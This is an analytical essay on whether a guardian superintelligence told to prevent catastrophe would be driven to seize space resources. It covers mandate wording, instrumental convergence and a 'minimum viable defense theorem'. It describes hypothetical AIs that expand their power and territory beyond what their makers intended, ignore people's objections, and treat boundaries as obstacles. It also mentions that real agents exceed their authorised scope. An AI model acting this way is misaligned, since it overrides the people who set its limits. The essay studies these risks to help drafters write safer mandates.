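# Would a superintelligence charged with preventing catastrophe have to expand into space?

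## What a guardian superintelligence is, and three ways to word its mandate

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. A guardian is a superintelligence assigned only to prevent catastrophe, not to pursue the good in general. It would stop a plague or a runaway machine that threatened everybody and, at least in principle, leave people to run the rest of their affairs. The writers who first proposed something like it expected technology to let smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, and they doubted that governments could monitor it all. They were thinking mostly about dangers on Earth.

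Suppose somebody builds a guardian superintelligence and tells it to prevent catastrophe. After ten years it finds an asteroid on course for Earth. Few people would complain if it deflected the asteroid, even if the people who wrote its instructions had only laboratory viruses and rival AIs in mind. After fifty years it picks up a plainly artificial signal from another star. This case is harder because whoever sent the signal might be dangerous some day, and a guardian that took its job seriously could conclude that it needs better telescopes, then probes, then industry at other stars. Nobody meant to let it do any of that. Whether it may go ahead depends on its mandate, the wording that fixes what it must do, where, and for how long.

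No guardian exists, and superintelligence itself "remains hypothetical", according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law might one day treat AI systems as persons. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) specified something close to a guardian, a "bounded superintelligent authority" whose constitutional role covers a single domain, such as monitoring existential risks. He proposed no implementation, did not claim that one would be feasible or desirable, and found no established literature that deals with such a role directly. His assumption that the machine at least tries to fulfil its mandate is useful here too, because the question about space arises with a guardian that obeys its instructions, while one that ignores them is a more familiar kind of disaster.

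### The AI Nanny and the Sysop

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, uses his definition in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. The idea of giving such a machine the job of protecting people came later, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described that job most concretely in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011).

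Goertzel starts from the Singularity, the point at which technology produces intelligence greater than ours and the future becomes very hard to predict. He thinks nobody knows how to make that go well, and nobody can halt technology in the meantime. So he suggests building a machine with the goal of "keeping things on the planet under control" while people work on the problem. Like a nanny, it would give up control once people were ready to manage without it.

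He gives this AI Nanny a good deal of power. Its intelligence would stand about as far above ours as ours stands above that of apes. It would connect to surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical. It would control a very large number of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. And it would have an explicit set of goals and choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. The goals he sketches are these:

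- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death, and scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
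- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

Read strictly, this mandate goes beyond guarding, because the fourth goal is a welfare programme. It also extends further beyond Earth than it first appears to. The fourth goal seems to cover asteroid strikes, since they could cause involuntary death on an enormous scale. The fifth goal has no geographic limit, and a rival AI being built on Mars could threaten the Nanny's position about as much as one being built on Earth.

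Goertzel briefly touches on the case of a signal from another star when he replies to an objection. The AI theorist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this holds for AIs competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no equals unless someone sneaked a rival past its defences or "it encountered alien minds". The exception hardly matters for a guardian confined to Earth, but with it Goertzel concedes that his reassurance about resource-seeking fails if another civilization turns up.

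The mandate also has a time limit, but Goertzel says he chose its length, 200 years, somewhat arbitrarily, for convenience of discussion. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), an academic version of the proposal, allows for two designs, one that delays the Singularity until people understand it better and one that prevents it permanently.

Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that keeps its good intentions while it redesigns itself into something vastly smarter. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon hold that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully benevolent AI. Their objection looks strong against anyone who offers the Nanny as a shortcut. The wording of the mandate would still matter, because even a perfectly engineered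 Nanny would only carry out the mandate it was given.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published ten years before Goertzel's essay, describes a superintelligence with a larger role. This "Sysop" (short for system operator) would serve as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Yudkowsky calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could ask it for nearly anything, but it would refuse to help them kill one another or take more than their share of resources.

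Yudkowsky argues for a single underlying authority by imagining many superintelligences, each in charge of its own community and each with its own idea of the good. Most are decent, but with enough of them, sooner or later one will be an aggressor that conquers every community without an impregnable defence. If defences are impregnable, nobody can stop a community's rulers from creating and torturing trillions of helpless minds. He thinks only a single underlying authority removes both problems, so he considers it likely that a benevolent AI would set up one system for the Solar System and "later, for all of human space".

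Those last words separate the Sysop from the Nanny. The Sysop goes wherever people go, because a bad community among the stars is as bad as one at home. Yudkowsky does not write this into the machine's instructions, either. He says that the programmers do not get to decide whether there should be a Sysop, and that the AI would adopt the role only if it predicted good results. Anyone who showed that the two problems were unreal would therefore remove his reason for expecting a Sysop. A guardian might thus gain territory that no one wrote into its mandate, because it predicted good results from covering it.

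Later writers have mostly limited the mandate to Earth. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) sorts proposals by how many advanced AIs end up existing. It puts the AI Nanny among the "one AI" solutions, in which the first powerful system prevents the creation of dangerous others. The paper defines a global solution as one that ensures that any AI on Earth is not dangerous. Yet in its ranking of possible futures, the one it expects to involve an AI Nanny also includes interstellar travel, so some people would live beyond the planet the AI guards. The paper does not address this mismatch, which is reasonable given its focus on AI safety on Earth, but anyone drafting a mandate would have to.

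### Open lists, closed lists

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The second part comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 definition, as Yudkowsky quotes it, includes outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) defines an existential risk more narrowly, as one that threatens human extinction. People who accept the broader definition still disagree about whether staying on Earth forever would be a loss of that size.

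A mandate can define threats with a closed list or an open one. A closed list names the threats the guardian may act on. If it leaves out asteroids, the guardian may be able to stop one but have no authority to do so. An open list covers anything that turns out to be a threat, including threats nobody knew about when the mandate was written. The guardian then judges what counts as a threat, and its judgement can lead it to act in ways its makers never considered.

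This would matter much less if the AI waited for orders. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, from a sovereign, which has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range objectives. The owners of a genie can leave the list vague because they decide case by case what counts. If an asteroid appears, they can order the genie to deflect it, and if a signal arrives, they can argue for a decade about what to do while the genie waits.

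A guardian cannot work entirely that way, because it is meant to act before people have noticed the danger. Its list has to settle in advance what a genie's owners can decide as they go. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that as machines become more autonomous, humans get fewer opportunities to step in in time. They cite the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed. Simple programs did harm there faster than a supervisor could react, and a guardian would be more complex and act beyond a single market.

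Mandates also tend to grow. Rost points out that independent bodies staffed by humans already expand their mandates beyond what their creators intended, and he expects the pressure to be stronger with a superintelligence. If the machine is better than any human institution at every task, there will always be a sensible-sounding case for giving it the next problem. His specification tries to limit this growth by letting human institutions suspend or dissolve the role and by requiring periodic reauthorization. He doubts that such limits would hold across so large a gap in ability, and he may be right, but limits that nobody wrote down would have no chance of holding.

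### Three sample mandates

Three sample mandates cover most of the range:

1. The named-threat mandate: prevent listed human-made dangers, on Earth, for 200 years.
2. The survival mandate: prevent human extinction from any cause, with no end date.
3. The potential mandate: prevent existential catastrophe from any cause, with no end date.

The first wording is a closed list, and its term comes from Goertzel. The technologies that worried him (AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology) would be reasonable entries. The other two wordings are open lists with no boundary in space or time, and they differ only in what the guardian has to prevent.

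Here is how each wording, read literally, applies to five threats. Vacuum decay, the least familiar of them, is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached.

| Threat | Named-threat mandate | Survival mandate | Potential mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | No | Yes, if it could kill everyone | Yes, also if survivors could never rebuild |
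| Natural pandemic | No | Yes, if it could kill everyone | Yes, also if survivors could never rebuild |
| Vacuum decay | No, unless the list includes a human-made trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Alien civilization | No | Yes, if it might exterminate humanity | Yes, also if it might confine humanity for good |
| AI built beyond Earth | No, or at most once it acts on Earth | Yes, if it might exterminate humanity | Yes, also if it might take most of humanity's future |

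The named-threat column is nearly empty, as it should be, but its last entry is a hard case. If settlers on Mars build an AI that attacks Earth, the danger is human-made and on Earth, but by then the guardian may have lost. A strict reader could say that the mandate covers the attack but gives no authority over the laboratory on Mars. A guardian that wanted to do its job well would prefer the looser reading, which would let it act there before an attack.

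The open mandates also have a limit: they cover disasters from any cause, but only those that humanity would not survive or recover from. Sotala and Yampolskiy put the threshold for a catastrophic risk at ten million deaths. A natural pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe by that standard, but neither open mandate would cover it, because humanity would survive and recover. An engineered pandemic of the same size would fall under the named-threat mandate if the list included engineered pandemics, since that mandate doesn't require everyone to be at risk. Someone who wants protection from the disasters people fear might do better with the named-threat mandate.

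The table does not specify the means a guardian may use. Deflecting an asteroid takes a spacecraft, but guarding against a civilization that may not exist could take almost any amount of matter and energy. The main dispute is whether a mandate that covers a threat also permits anything that would help against it.

### Distances

How much a guardian could do away from Earth depends on the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, because neither ships nor messages can travel faster. Within the Solar System, the delays are inconvenient but manageable. Sunlight reaches Earth in about eight minutes and Neptune in about four hours. A guardian on Earth could run machines in the asteroid belt and exchange a question and answer with them in well under two hours.

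Beyond the Solar System, signals take years or even millions of years to arrive. Light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, and a craft moving at a tenth of that speed would take 42. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. A probe at the nearest star that asked Earth for permission would wait more than eight years for the answer, and one at the far edge of the galaxy would wait well over 100,000. Nobody could run a genie at such distances, so anything a guardian sent there would have to act by itself, on a list written before it left.

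If the signal came from a star 200 light-years away and the guardian heard it in its fiftieth year, the signal would already be 200 years old. A reply sent at once would arrive in the guardian's year 250, 50 years after a 200-year mandate had expired, and any response to the reply would reach Earth in year 450. Under the survival mandate or the potential mandate, the guardian would still be on duty to receive it.

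## The argument that an open mandate leads a guardian into space

The survival mandate and the potential mandate tell a guardian what to prevent, and they put no limit on how it goes about it. A machine that took either wording literally might end up mining the Solar System even if nothing out there ever threatened anyone. The argument for that conclusion has six premises:

1. The guardian's list of threats is open.
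2. Some threats come from beyond Earth.
3. The duty has no end date.
4. The chance of failure never reaches zero.
5. More matter, energy and knowledge would lower that chance.
6. Nothing in the mandate counts against taking them.

If all six hold, the guardian keeps acquiring matter, energy and knowledge for as long as it exists. Almost everything it could acquire in the Solar System lies beyond Earth, so it expands to the asteroids and eventually to other stars.

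Under the six premises, a guardian with no wish to dominate anybody could still expand beyond the Solar System, because it is trying to keep people alive and nobody gave it a reason to stop. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12*, on a chapter of Bostrom's book, include a complaint by the psychologist Steven Pinker that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". That may be fair to some of them, but it doesn't apply to this argument.

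The argument also assumes, though the list omits it, that the guardian always picks the option that scores best on its mandate. A guardian that accepts any option with a good enough score might behave quite differently.

### The threats and the term

The first premise holds for the survival mandate and the potential mandate because their lists are open by definition. The named-threat mandate has a closed list, but the argument still partly applies to it, because the list limits which threats the guardian may fight and not which resources it may use. A guardian told only to prevent engineered pandemics on Earth could still want to use the asteroid belt to build computers that model every virus anyone might make. Closing the list removes some reasons for expansion, such as watching for alien signals, but not others.

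Some threats, such as asteroids, come from beyond Earth, and they give a guardian its most sympathetic reason to expand into space. But the argument depends on them less than it appears to, because an AI concerned only with threats on Earth could still want the resources of space to prevent them. Proof that no aliens exist and that no asteroid will ever hit Earth would remove the most sympathetic reason for expansion without defeating the argument.

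The missing end date matters a great deal because it makes a small, permanent reduction in risk count for much more. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is ten in ten million per century, and that a project in space would permanently lower it to nine in ten million. A guardian with a 200-year term can count only two centuries of benefit, so for it the project removes a risk of about two in ten million. A guardian with no end date can count the project's effect on how long humanity lasts on average, which rises from 100 million years to about 111 million.

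The exact figures mean little, because a risk is very unlikely to stay constant for that long, but the direction is right. A longer duty makes a small permanent improvement more valuable and gives slow projects time to become useful. For example, a fleet that takes 5,000 years to build would be useless to a guardian whose duty ends after 200.

A guardian's term may also be extended. Goertzel suggests that if his AI Nanny's 200 years run out before people have solved the hard problems, one obvious possibility is to launch it again for a couple of hundred years more. A machine that cared only about its own term would ignore the next one. But people who expected to renew it would probably want it to prepare, and it would then start to plan as a permanent guardian would.

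### The million paperclips

The claim that the chance of failure never reaches zero became famous through the example of an AI that makes paperclips. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes ways an AI could cause disaster while pursuing a goal that sounded harmless. In one, which he calls "infrastructure profusion", the AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for serving its goal, at the expense of the people living there. In one of his examples, an AI given the job of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, converts the Solar System into "computronium", matter arranged to be as good as possible at computing.

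Bostrom argues that an AI might not stop even if its goal is a fixed amount of something, such as a million paperclips. A sensible Bayesian AI holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. It never puts the probability that it has miscounted at exactly zero, because its sensors might be faulty. Another count would make the probability of failure slightly smaller. If the AI cares about nothing else, it counts again, makes a few spare paperclips, and perhaps builds an enormous computer to think about obscure ways in which it could have gone wrong.

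In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher considers another remedy, letting the AI stop when it is, say, 95 per cent sure. Bostrom answers that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95 per cent by a route people would find natural. Danaher admits he doesn't know what to make of this, since Bostrom always seems to have another possibility in reserve. His reaction seems fair, because a machine that is 95 per cent sure after one count doesn't need an enormous computer, and Bostrom's reply shows only that the threshold could fail.

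The paperclip maker has finished its task and only doubts that it has, but a guardian can never finish, because a day without a catastrophe doesn't rule one out the next day. So the premise that the guardian's chance of failure never reaches zero is very strong.

A threshold looks more promising for a guardian than for the paperclip maker, because people already run dams and airlines to standards of tolerable risk. The mandate could require the guardian to keep the chance of human extinction below one in a million per century and otherwise to leave things alone. If the guardian has to be certain that the risk is below that line, it will keep gathering evidence with telescopes, surveys and simulations, just as the paperclip maker keeps recounting its paperclips. It can stop if it only has to meet the standard on its best current estimate.

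The argument also assumes that more resources would reduce the risk, which doesn't follow from the risk being permanent. If empty space might decay on its own, and no amount of matter would change the odds, then the danger is real but gives the guardian no reason to gather matter.

### Whether resources help

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that resources help with nearly everything. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, summarize these as drives to be rational, protect oneself, acquire resources, preserve one's utility function (the numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent acts on) and avoid counterfeit utility, a high score that corresponds to no real success.

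Omohundro's argument about "drives" concerns what is useful for reaching a goal, not appetites. On the Self-Aware Systems website, he gives the example of playing good chess. He reasons that if better algorithms would help you play better, you should improve your algorithms. He thinks the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, and to committees, companies and bacteria as well as machines. The exceptions are what he calls "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off.

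Goertzel replies that these arguments are mainly evolutionary and don't fit an AI without equals, but the chess player isn't fighting for survival and still gains from better algorithms. Omohundro also says explicitly that his drives are not restricted to evolved systems. Goertzel treats his two exceptions, a smuggled-in rival and an encounter with aliens, as events that either happen or don't, whereas a guardian has to act on the chance that they will. It can't put that chance at zero, so both exceptions apply from the start. If its goals include staying stronger than everybody else, as the AI Nanny's do, it also needs more resources whenever everybody else gets richer. Goertzel's reassurance may be good enough over 200 years, when aliens are unlikely to turn up, but the exceptions outweigh it for a guardian with an open list of catastrophes to prevent and no end date.

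In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a better objection. He points out that people wrongly infer that something would be rational to pursue because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. He also imagines an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for it because that would delay the milk.

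Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would be biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that offer more choices later, but not towards acquiring resources. These biases can be mild. In one example with three options, the option that leaves least to chance comes out best about 38 per cent of the time and the one that leaves most to chance about 29 per cent.

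This is less reassuring about a guardian than it seems, because somebody writes a guardian's goal rather than picking it at random. That goal could be strongly biased towards resources even though all possible desires taken together are not. Likewise, Omohundro's point about almost any goal can't settle the matter for a particular one. Gallow's considerations still apply: what the guardian would give up to pursue resources, how likely it would be to succeed, and what alternatives it has.

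A small mathematical result supports the same argument. If an agent gains new plans without giving anything up, and all its old plans keep their value, its best plan must be at least as good as before, since the old best plan is still available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out this result along with its limits: actual acquisition takes time, may change the environment, and may provoke responses that reduce its value. A guardian that starts dismantling asteroids lowers the value of some of its old plans, because those plans relied on governments not being afraid of it.

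Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that AI agents will seek power. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and more. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might count as power of this kind, but he calls that connection "a bit more tenuous" because it assumes that generic resources help with any goal.

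His most useful point for a guardian is that agents want different kinds of power. An "easy to please" agent thinks nearly every outcome is fine and wants protection against a few terrible ones, while a "hard to please" agent thinks nearly every outcome is poor and wants to make a few wonderful ones more likely. A construction in one of his proofs illustrates the difference. With ten possible outcomes, one kind of power lets you rule out a single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another kind lets you raise one outcome's chance to 3 in 12 and leaves each of the others at 1 in 12.

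An agent that fears one outcome and likes all the others equally prefers to eliminate the one it fears, since making another outcome more likely would still leave a 1 in 12 chance of disaster. An agent that strongly wants one outcome prefers to make that outcome more likely, because this gives it a 3 in 12 chance, compared with 1 in 9 if it eliminated a different outcome.

A guardian under the survival mandate is about as easy to satisfy as an agent can be, because it values all futures with people in them equally and wants only to avoid futures without them. It should therefore want the power to block those outcomes. Preventing an asteroid strike, for example, takes good telescopes and some interceptors, which is far less than taking over the asteroid belt. A guardian under the potential mandate is harder to satisfy, since it must also prevent futures in which people survive but never achieve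 much.

Tarsney also thinks nearly absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has very large drawbacks. If humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is already 99.9999 per cent, a guardian's prospects are excellent and it should be only faintly tempted, but it will still act on that temptation if it recognizes no drawbacks.

### The price of the asteroid belt

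For example, a guardian might score its options only by the probability of catastrophe in the coming century. If it stays at home, the probability is ten in ten million. If it mines the asteroid belt and builds better detectors and interceptors from the metal, the probability falls to nine in ten million, so it chooses to mine.

People's objections don't enter the guardian's score. Gallow observes that a cost is something you don't want. People may have other plans for the belt, or may want it left alone, but a guardian that cares only about the probability of catastrophe has no reason to respect those wishes, so using the belt costs it nothing. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, since it would only make the guardian better at finding the next tenth of a unit.

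If the mandate also counts losses, the guardian may expand only if the risk removed, multiplied by the value protected, exceeds everything people would lose by the project. The value protected is the lives of the 8 billion people alive today, and the loss is converted into lives so that the two sides are comparable. Suppose that two further projects are available after the belt, each with half the benefit of the one before, and that each of the three causes a loss equivalent to 300 lives.

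| Project | Chance of catastrophe, in ten million | Expected lives saved | Cost in lives | Counting risk alone | With the cost term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 10 to 9 | 800 | 300 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Moons of Jupiter | 9 to 8.5 | 400 | 300 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Mercury | 8.5 to 8.25 | 200 | 300 | Goes ahead | Stops |

The figures are invented, but the same pattern holds as long as each new project brings a smaller benefit and costs don't shrink with it. A guardian with a cost term eventually stops, while one without it continues indefinitely.

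A dangerous world can undo this, and so can a large enough estimate of what the guardian protects. If the chance of catastrophe were one in ten, and mining the belt cut it to nine in a hundred, the project would save 80 million lives in expectation, and it would be hard to name a cost that ought to prevent it. Under the potential mandate, it would be natural to count everybody who might ever live. If that comes to ten million billion people, removing a risk of one in ten million is worth a billion lives, and every project in the table passes easily even though the mandate still includes the cost term.

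So a drafter who wants the penalty to restrain the guardian has to cap the value that can outweigh it or rule some things out entirely. The AI Nanny's inhibition against anything that a strong majority of people would oppose works in the second way, because no amount of risk reduction can override it. Bostrom similarly makes an exception to his paperclip argument for goals with added elements that "penalize strategies that have excessively wide-ranging impacts on the world". Tarsney also leaves room for an agent that is averse to seeking power even where power would serve its other goals. The reading-group notes include suggestions to use short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. One commenter there would cap the energy that an AI may use, though he isn't sure how much safety this would add.

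Even the guardian without a cost term must consider whether the mining could cause the catastrophe. Mining removes a risk of one in ten million. If it also adds a larger risk, through a misdirected asteroid or a war started out of alarm, the guardian should stay on Earth by its own standard. A superintelligence might be able to be confident to one part in ten million that moving asteroids around the inner Solar System is safe, but when the existing risk is this small, it is hard to be sure of reducing it further. The premise that more resources lower the risk is therefore weakest when the world is already safe.

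### Warning and duty

People can use the six premises to warn whoever drafts a mandate that a guardian with an open list of catastrophes to prevent, no end date and no regard for the downsides of its actions may take the Solar System apart with good intentions, and that the mandate should therefore be better written. They can also use the premises to argue that a guardian that stays on Earth is neglecting its duty and should be allowed to expand into space.

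The warning needs much less support than the duty. It requires only a fair chance that a literal-minded machine would reason this way, even if the reasoning is bad. A one-in-ten chance would be ample reason to spend a few hours on the mandate's wording. The duty holds only if the reasoning is correct, so expansion must really lower the risk, and by enough to justify what the guardian takes.

AI agents already sometimes exceed the scope their operators authorized. These cases show that a system can treat a boundary as an obstacle to its task, which is a reason to write limits into a guardian's goal rather than trust it to infer them. They don't show that the agents wanted resources in general, and they have no bearing on whether expansion would make anyone safer.

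Fiction writers gave this warning long before philosophers did. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), which *Superintelligence 12* mentions as an early case of an AI that does what people asked in a way they never wanted, robots follow a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take away whatever might hurt somebody, until people have nothing left to do, and they spread from planet to planet because people live on other planets too. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer that must not let a human being come to harm gains control over matter and remakes physical reality so that nobody can die. Neither machine has anything like a cost term. Williamson's robots go where people live, whereas the guardian in the asteroid example has reason to go to uninhabited places for their metal.

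The case for a duty appears most directly in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where people have argued about AI risk for years. Its author calls it a quick draft after a few hours' thought. It concerns a world in which friendly AIs defend people against hostile ones, and the argument has four conditions:

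- Several superintelligent AIs exist at once, some attacking and some defending, perhaps because nobody performed a "pivotal act", a single decisive move that stops others from building dangerous AI.
- The defensive AIs do what their human controllers want, and those humans don't effectively settle space.
- A hostile AI escapes into space.
- It can gather enough resources there to build a decisive weapon.

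The weapon might be a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or a meteorite steered towards us and large enough to cause extinction. If all four conditions hold, the author concludes, attack beats defence and humanity may die out. The second condition is the relevant one for anyone drafting a mandate. The controllers might be companies, police forces or armies, and the author notes that space might lie outside their organization's mandate. A guardian with the named-threat mandate would be in that position if it were watching a laboratory on Mars that it had no authority to act against.

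The author derives a "minimum viable defense theorem" from this. If gathering resources can give someone a decisive advantage, a successful defender must gather enough to beat any weapon an attacker could build from what is left. Let R be all the resources within reach and D the defender's share, so that the attacker can have at most R − D. Let k be the amount the defender needs for each unit the attacker has. The defender is safe if D is at least k × (R − D), which means holding at least k/(1 + k) of R. If defence takes as many resources as attack, k is 1 and the defender needs half. If defence takes a tenth as many, the defender needs about 9 per cent, and if it takes ten times as many, about 91 per cent. Nobody knows the value of k. One commenter thinks that large structures in space would be easy to wreck from Earth with a projectile that takes few resources. The author tends to agree,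 but replies that an AI further out could make the same threat with more resources.

So the theorem would justify a great deal of expansion, if it were true. As it stands, it is nearly a restatement of what "successful" means, since a defence that can beat anything an attacker could build will beat whatever the attacker does build. Its weak point is R, which includes everything the defender hasn't taken, as if the attacker could collect it all undisturbed. In practice an escaped AI would have to reach the resources, turn them into a weapon and aim it, and an attentive defender could interrupt. If the guardian would notice and stop an escaped AI within a year, then R is only what such an AI could assemble in a year, which might be a tiny fraction of the Solar System. Telescopes and a few fast spacecraft might then protect against it as well as an occupation would. They would still be off Earth,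 so the argument still supports some presence in space, but not taking half of everything.

The first condition also fits a guardian poorly. A guardian that succeeds on Earth prevents the contest between attacking and defending AIs from starting. The scenario returns only if a rival evades the guardian, which is the first of Goertzel's exceptions. The author doesn't treat expansion as the only answer, and offers the result as a possible reason to support a pause in AI development, to perform a pivotal act, or to give defensive AI to people who intend to occupy enough of space. Everyone could stay on Earth under the first two options.

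The post also contains a second version of the theorem, about knowledge. If inventing new weapons can give a decisive advantage, a successful defence must invent enough to withstand any weapon that could come from science it hasn't yet discovered. A guardian could never tell whether it had met this standard, because it would have to know what the undiscovered science contains. It would therefore have to keep building laboratories for as long as there was anything left to learn, whereas under the version about matter it could count the asteroids and work out when it had enough.

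## The case for a mandate limited in cause, place and time

Someone who worries about where an open list of dangers leads can give the guardian a smaller job. The best reason to do so is that the dangers that seem to need a guardian are human-made and near. Hostile AI and engineered diseases may arrive within a few decades, they start on Earth, and governments may be too slow to stop them. People have always lived with the threat of asteroids and supervolcanoes, and protection against them can probably wait another two centuries, until a safer and wiser humanity can decide for itself what to do in space.

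In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of these dangers destroys humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. He discussed the figures in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, the risk from unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals at odds with ours) at 1 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. His estimate for asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and exploding stars combined was about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from supervolcanoes.

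Over a 200-year term, then, the total risk from natural hazards is about 2 in 10,000. If the second century were as dangerous as the first, the risk from all dangers together would be about 3 in 10. The natural figure leaves out diseases that nobody designed. MichaelA, a forum writer, points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord doesn't class these as natural because air travel and other changes have altered how they spread. Ord puts their risk at another 1 in 10,000 a century, and including them doubles the 200-year natural figure to 4 in 10,000.

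Ord presents all of these as personal estimates that could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA suspects that the uncertainty is larger than that. The figure for natural risk can be checked with less reliance on judgement, because our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody each century, our chance of surviving this long would be about 2 in a billion. Ord infers that the natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 a century, or 1 in 1,000 over the guardian's term. The inference covers undiscovered natural hazards, though it works better for extinction than for a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

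These figures cap what a wider mandate could gain during the term. Removing every natural hazard on Ord's list would eliminate a risk of 2 in 10,000, or 1.6 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. That is a large benefit to give up, but if the wider powers added even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the guardian itself did something irreparable, the expected loss would be five times the gain. Nobody knows the real chance. The short mandate makes sense if a machine with broad powers is more dangerous than volcanoes, which pose a risk of only 1 in 10,000 a century.

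Goertzel has a different reason for a time limit. Most of the premises behind his AI Nanny are factual claims about technology, but one is the value judgement that restraining new technology permanently or for a very long time would be bad. A guardian that holds back dangerous inventions therefore has to leave at some point, and he hopes that 200 years of research under its protection would help people understand much better what is possible.

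Yudkowsky argues for small jobs because he thinks engineers could more safely build an AI limited to them. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that waits for orders, like Bostrom's genie, and can complete each one with a bounded amount of effort. Such an AI can ask its users what they meant, before and during the work, and needs only as much power as the job takes. Explaining one job to it, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, may be easier than explaining everything people value. The entry describes the gain as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

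A small, well-chosen job can matter a great deal. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, though researchers mostly use it for events that decisively improve humanity's odds. One candidate is an AI that prevents anybody from creating a hostile superintelligence, ideally only for a while and with acceptable collateral damage. A guardian with the named-threat mandate would do roughly that for 200 years. It would act without waiting for orders, unlike a pure task-directed AI, but people could still finish the job, switch the machine off and decide the rest themselves, which is the attraction of both.

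### Human-made dangers only

Limiting the mandate by cause would exclude asteroids, volcanoes, natural diseases and aliens, along with any human-made danger that nobody thought to name. By Ord's estimates, a mandate limited to unaligned AI and engineered pandemics would cover about 80 per cent of the total risk of 1 in 6.

A closed list of causes would omit human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, which is a more serious problem than omitting asteroids, the usual objection. According to MichaelA's post, Ord puts the risk from such "unforeseen" dangers at 1 in 30 a century. That is about 1 in 15 over 200 years, more than 300 times the natural risk. A drafter can add asteroids without widening the mandate much, because deflecting an asteroid is a task that ends, but can't list an invention that doesn't exist yet.

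A determined guardian could also stretch a closed list of causes. If the list names engineered pandemics, the guardian could claim authority over schools and interest rates without adding an entry, because teaching biology makes an engineered pandemic slightly more likely, and so does a recession that leaves biologists unemployed and angry. The Arbital entry on pivotal acts restricts the term because researchers make similar arguments. It gives the example of someone who wants an AI safety grant to study unemployed truck drivers, and who argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Each step is possible, but the study would be one small influence among many on whether countries race.

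The reply is to limit each entry to the last few steps before the harm. For a pandemic, these might be designing, making, holding and releasing the pathogen. The guardian would then miss some early opportunities to prevent an attack, but schools would stay outside its mandate.

### On Earth only

The words "on Earth" in the named-threat mandate could refer to where a danger starts, where it does its damage, or where the guardian may act. If they refer to where the danger starts, the guardian can do nothing about the rival AI on Mars until a copy of it is running on Earth. If they refer to where the damage falls, the guardian may fly to Mars and close the laboratory. If they refer to where the guardian may act, it can treat the laboratory as a threat but must act from Earth, for example by stopping shipments of computer chips.

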